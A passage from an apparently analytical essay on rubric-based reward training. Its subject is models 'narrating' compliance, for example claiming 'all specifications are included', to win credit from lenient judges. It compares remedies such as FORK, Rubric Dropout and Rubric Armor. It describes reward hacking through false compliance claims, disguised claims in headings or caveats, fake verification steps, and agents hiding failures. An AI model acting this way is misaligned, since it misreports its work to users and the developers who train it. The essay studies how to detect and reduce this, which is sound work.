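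The two prescriptive rules in the report don't mention disclaimers or hedges. Either Moonshot gave the critic fuller instructions than it published, or the critic applied the rules more broadly than they were written. A ban on disclaimers and hedges would exclude honest caveats, most of which the published rule against self-justification would allow.

| Text added to an answer | Published rule | Broader ban | What the reader loses without it |
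|---|---|---|---|
| "I avoided superlatives." | Penalised | Penalised | Nothing |
| "This runs to seventy words, because the safety notice takes thirty." | Allowed | Probably penalised | The news that a limit was broken |
| "I might be wrong about the boiling time." | Allowed | Penalised | A reason to check the figure |
| "I've tried to give each line 9 or 13 syllables, but please check." | Probably penalised | Penalised | A warning about something models do badly |

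The last row is similar to the poem example in OpenAI's Model Spec, where leaving out the note counts as a violation. Moonshot's rule would encourage a model to leave the note out. OpenAI's approach is better, because readers learn from the note that the count may be wrong.

A developer could avoid much of the conflict by penalising only statements that the answer succeeded, not statements that it failed or may have failed. Moonshot suggests something similar when it says future versions may handle calibrated uncertainty more finely. The February 2026 revision of its report still contains both rules and the admission about overconfidence, but this doesn't show how Moonshot trained later models.

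### Charging for unnecessary sentences

Rules like Moonshot's penalise narration directly, while other remedies work indirectly. Requiring judges to quote evidence reduces the reward a model gets for narration, the matching route kept a model from copying narration on science questions, and confessions give the model a separate place to report. Three methods from 2026 change the reward or the rubric instead. None of the studies behind these three methods measured narration, so any effect on it is an inference from how the methods work.

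*Eat Your Precision* starts from the observation that a rubric mostly rewards an answer for what it includes. Its method, FORK, also measures precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines precision P with rubric coverage R:

reward = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

The two count equally when β = 1, and a larger β gives more weight to coverage. A high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other.

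The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with several rewards, then had GPT-5.4 grade the answers. The "Preferred to original" column shows how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred a trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to original | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
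| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Preference for the whole answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The third row is the closest to Meta's remedy. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring the answer to be correct and the other requiring every part of it to be needed, "with nothing repeated, padded, tangential". This hardly helped, probably because the rule against padding had too little weight. Medical rubrics in this dataset have about 30 criteria on average, so if all had equal weight, breaking that rule would lower the reward by about 3%, and an extra paragraph could easily make up the difference. Under Meta's all-or-nothing reward, an answer that breaks one rule gets nothing. A criterion against narration may therefore work in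 one training run and fail in another, even with the same wording and judge.

The method in the whole-answer preference row is closer to Moonshot's. A grader compared each new answer with one from the original model, considering coverage, correctness and necessity together. This method did nearly as well as FORK on preference, but its answers covered less of the rubric.

FORK would probably discourage true narration in short answers. Suppose a kettle description consists of four necessary, correct sentences and satisfies the whole rubric, so P and R are both 1. Adding an unnecessary fifth sentence, "I avoided superlatives", lowers P to 0.8 and the reward to about 0.89. In an answer with forty necessary sentences, the same line lowers the reward by only about 0.01. It might also not lower the reward at all, because a language model discards greetings, transitions and other purely organisational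 text before scoring, and it could treat narration the same way.

False narration is harder for FORK to handle. To decide which sentences are necessary, a grader finds the sentences responsible for each criterion that the answer has met. Those sentences share one point of credit per criterion. Suppose the description leaves out the boiling time but says "all specifications are included", and the judge wrongly passes the criterion about boiling time. The grader is instructed to accept that verdict and look for its basis. It should reject a sentence that merely touches on the topic, but if it doesn't, the false claim receives the whole point and counts as necessary.

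The check for correctness may not catch the claim either. Its instructions have a separate verdict, "na", for sentences with nothing to check, including comments on the answer itself. A grader following them could mark "I avoided superlatives" as "na" even if the description contains "finest".

One of the methods the researchers compared with FORK gives more weight to criteria that forbid something, and in that method they did anticipate narration. The prompt for setting the weights includes the warning that an answer's "own statements about what it avoids do not raise the weight". This stops such statements from affecting a criterion's weight, but they can still affect the verdict on whether the answer met it.

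One printed example suggests that FORK can discourage the related habit of adding checks that look reassuring but test nothing. Two models calculated the work done by a force on a particle moving around a circle. The model trained on coverage alone got the right answer, 2π, and then added a step to "verify" it. There it wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero, explained away the contradiction and kept 2π. The model trained with FORK gave only the calculation.

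FORK also helped with rubric criteria that forbid something. The original model met 40.4% of these, the model trained on coverage alone met 37.2%, the version with the two general criteria met 34.0%, and FORK with β = 1.25 met 42.9%. The differences are modest, but they suggest that penalizing unnecessary text enforces prohibitions better than adding another prohibition to a long list.

### Hiding part of the rubric

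*Rubric Dropout* leaves a random share of a prompt's criteria out of the reward at each training step, but always keeps at least three. It scores all sixteen answers to the prompt on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they also had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to questions from outside the training data. Without dropout, which removes about half the grading criteria, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Dropout slowed the decline. Between steps 400 and 600, the medical score from Claude averaged 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it. The gain on science questions was larger, from 50.4% to 57.4%. Most settings had a single training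 run, so the medical gain could be luck.

The study also reports an "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude rejected. Despite its name, it measures how lenient the judge was, regardless of what the answer said about itself. Dropping half the criteria lowered it from 40.4% to 37.2% on medical questions and from 37.3% to 29.5% on science.

How much dropout would do against narration depends on how broad the claim is. "I avoided superlatives" can help with only one criterion, and if half the criteria drop out, that one counts in half the steps. Suppose instead that "all instructions are followed" persuades the judge to pass four criteria that the answer failed. The chance that at least one of them still counts is

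1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94

so the blanket claim is rewarded almost every time. The study's own analysis points the same way. Dropout leaves the average advantage of an answer unchanged apart from its scale, and adds the most noise when that advantage rests on a single criterion. A model trained this way might give up specific claims and keep the vague ones, which are harder for a reader to check.

A refinement called block dropout removes similar criteria together. For example, three criteria in one medical rubric cover the age after which an elbow injury in children becomes rare. Dropping each criterion independently with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight, while block dropout removes them half the time. Block dropout improved Claude's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two subjects and three model sizes.

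A developer who combined dropout with a rule against narration would have to exempt the rule, or dropout would often remove it too. The study mentions such exemptions as a possibility but didn't test them. In a rubric of thirty equally weighted criteria, dropping half of the others would raise the rule's share of the reward from 1/30 to about 1/15. That might help, but concentrating the reward on fewer criteria has risks. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which a prompt's answers differed most scored lower than ordinary training, at 27.0% on medical questions.

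### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for a rubric's weaknesses before a model can exploit them. After one language model writes a rubric, an attacker writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task. If a verifier gives that answer full marks, a separate judge who hasn't seen the rubric decides whether the answer's flaw is real and serious. If so, a repair agent revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria remain.

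For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might require only that the answer name Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks, so the repaired rubric adds a check for such errors. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, the repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired ones and 74.0% for the best competing method. They then trained three small models with the rubrics, and RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. The verifier during training was GPT-4.1-mini and the judge afterwards was GPT-4.1, so a model that had learned to score well with one might also have scored well with the other. Yang and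 colleagues describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect.

This process would probably leave most narration in place. A true statement such as "I avoided superlatives" isn't a serious failure, so the judge would not confirm it as a successful attack. The attacker is also told to submit an answer "rather than a plan or instructions to the grader". That keeps the attacks realistic, but it may discourage text aimed at a grader, like that in the physics answer.

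When a judge accepts a false claim, the rubric may not be at fault. "No superlatives" is a good criterion, and a judge that passes "our finest kettle" has misapplied it. Rewording the criterion as "Contains no word such as 'finest', 'best' or 'quietest'" could still help a weak judge by giving it specific words to look for. Yang and colleagues require criteria to include the facts needed to apply them. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the repaired rubrics raised accuracy on one set of difficult pairs from 63.4% to 71.5%.

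In their comparison of different kinds of attack, accuracy rose to 77.1% when the attacker had to write a flawed answer, but only to 71.7% when it just described possible faults. This suggests that a developer worried about narration could write answers that break one constraint and claim to have kept it, and test the judge on them before training begins. If the judge accepts these answers, the developer needs to warn it about such claims or use another judge.

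### What a user can put in the prompt

A shop owner who can't change how her assistant was trained can still change what she types. OpenAI and Anthropic give little advice on narration specifically, but OpenAI more broadly prefers text that is ready to use, and Anthropic has recently moved towards giving context instead of prohibitions. Both preferences suggest writing "Reply with only the text that will appear on the product page" instead of "Don't tell me how you followed my instructions". The first version also rules out greetings and offers of further help, and it doesn't mention narration.

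Judging by the closest evidence, the prohibition usually wouldn't backfire. Safeguards in the prompt nearly always kept Chen and colleagues' model from mentioning its hidden criteria, and Rana found that a ban usually suppresses a likely word and only occasionally primes an unlikely one. So a prohibition will probably help with an assistant that already narrates, but may occasionally cause narration in an answer that would have had none. Neither study covered claims of compliance, and both used small models.

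One or two tries in a chat window show very little about whether an instruction reduces narration, but a developer who sends the same prompt thousands of times can test it. If 18% of answers contain narration and a new instruction halves that rate, about 225 answers with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided that the answers are independent.

Where the instruction appears probably matters too. Reminders work well at the end of a prompt, and early instructions can become less effective in a long conversation, so an instruction about narration should go just before the answer it applies to.

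The instruction "Only the text" leaves the assistant nowhere to say that it couldn't meet a constraint. Coding agents concealed more failures when the user demanded a strict format. The shop owner could add, "If you can't meet a requirement, say which one on a separate line that begins with PROBLEM." If her software publishes the descriptions automatically, it can request separate fields for the description and any problems, and publish only the description. The assistant may fill the problems field with "None, all requirements met", but customers won't see it. This is the most dependable remedy for text that goes straight into a website, because it works even if the model keeps narrating its compliance. It doesn't help in ordinary chat, where the reader sees everything the assistant writes.

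### Would a model learn to hide its claims?

The main objection to penalising narration is that a model may learn to make the same claims less openly. A penalty applies only to wording that a judge recognises as narration. If the judge still gives credit for the claims, the model gains by rewording them to avoid the penalty.

Moonshot's rule leaves room for models to narrate their compliance, because it exempts text that simply describes the content of an answer. A model could replace "I kept this under sixty words" with the heading "A 58-word description", or open with "In plain terms, without superlatives:". It could also exploit the exemption for honest uncertainty by phrasing a claim of compliance as a caveat, such as "I've tried to avoid superlatives".

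In the earlier example of Meta's reward, a claim raised the expected reward only if the judge caught it less than about 6% of the time. It is hard to disguise a sentence that well, but easier to disguise a heading. Under a weighted rubric, where being caught removes only a few per cent of the reward, even a poorly disguised claim could raise the expected reward.

None of the studies described here tested whether penalizing narration leads to hidden claims. The clean set of jokes from Meta's model contains no hidden claims, but it is a single answer. Mahmoud and colleagues found that stronger judges reduce rubric exploitation but don't eliminate it, so a model that stopped narrating could probably still get some credit it hadn't earned. The science answers that turned into outlines also show that a lenient judge can reward empty text that makes no explicit claim.

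The most suggestive evidence is a side effect Moonshot admits, which is that answers can sound more confident. An answer without hedges doesn't claim to be correct, yet a reader will probably trust it more than one that says "this may not be accurate". The answer conveys confidence through its tone, which she can't check as she could a statement. However, Moonshot attributes this to rules that penalise hedging, not to a model evading a ban on claims.

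The objection is much weaker for true narration. In the invented deletion test, removing a true claim changed the score by only 0.01, so a small penalty would outweigh the benefit of including one, and a model that has kept the constraint would gain almost nothing by disguising the claim. A false claim raised the score by 0.20, which leaves a strong incentive to find other wording. It therefore makes sense to fix the judge first, so that claims don't raise the score, and then add a rule against the remaining narration.

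A developer could test for hidden claims by training two copies of a model with the same judge, one with the rule and one without. A stronger judge would then count the criteria that the training judge wrongly passed for each copy. If the rule removes narration and wrong passes also fall, it has probably stopped the exploit. If narration disappears but wrong passes stay level, either the model has learned another way to get them or narration never caused them. Deleting headings, caveats and other places where claims could be hidden, then grading the answers again, would help show which explanation is right.
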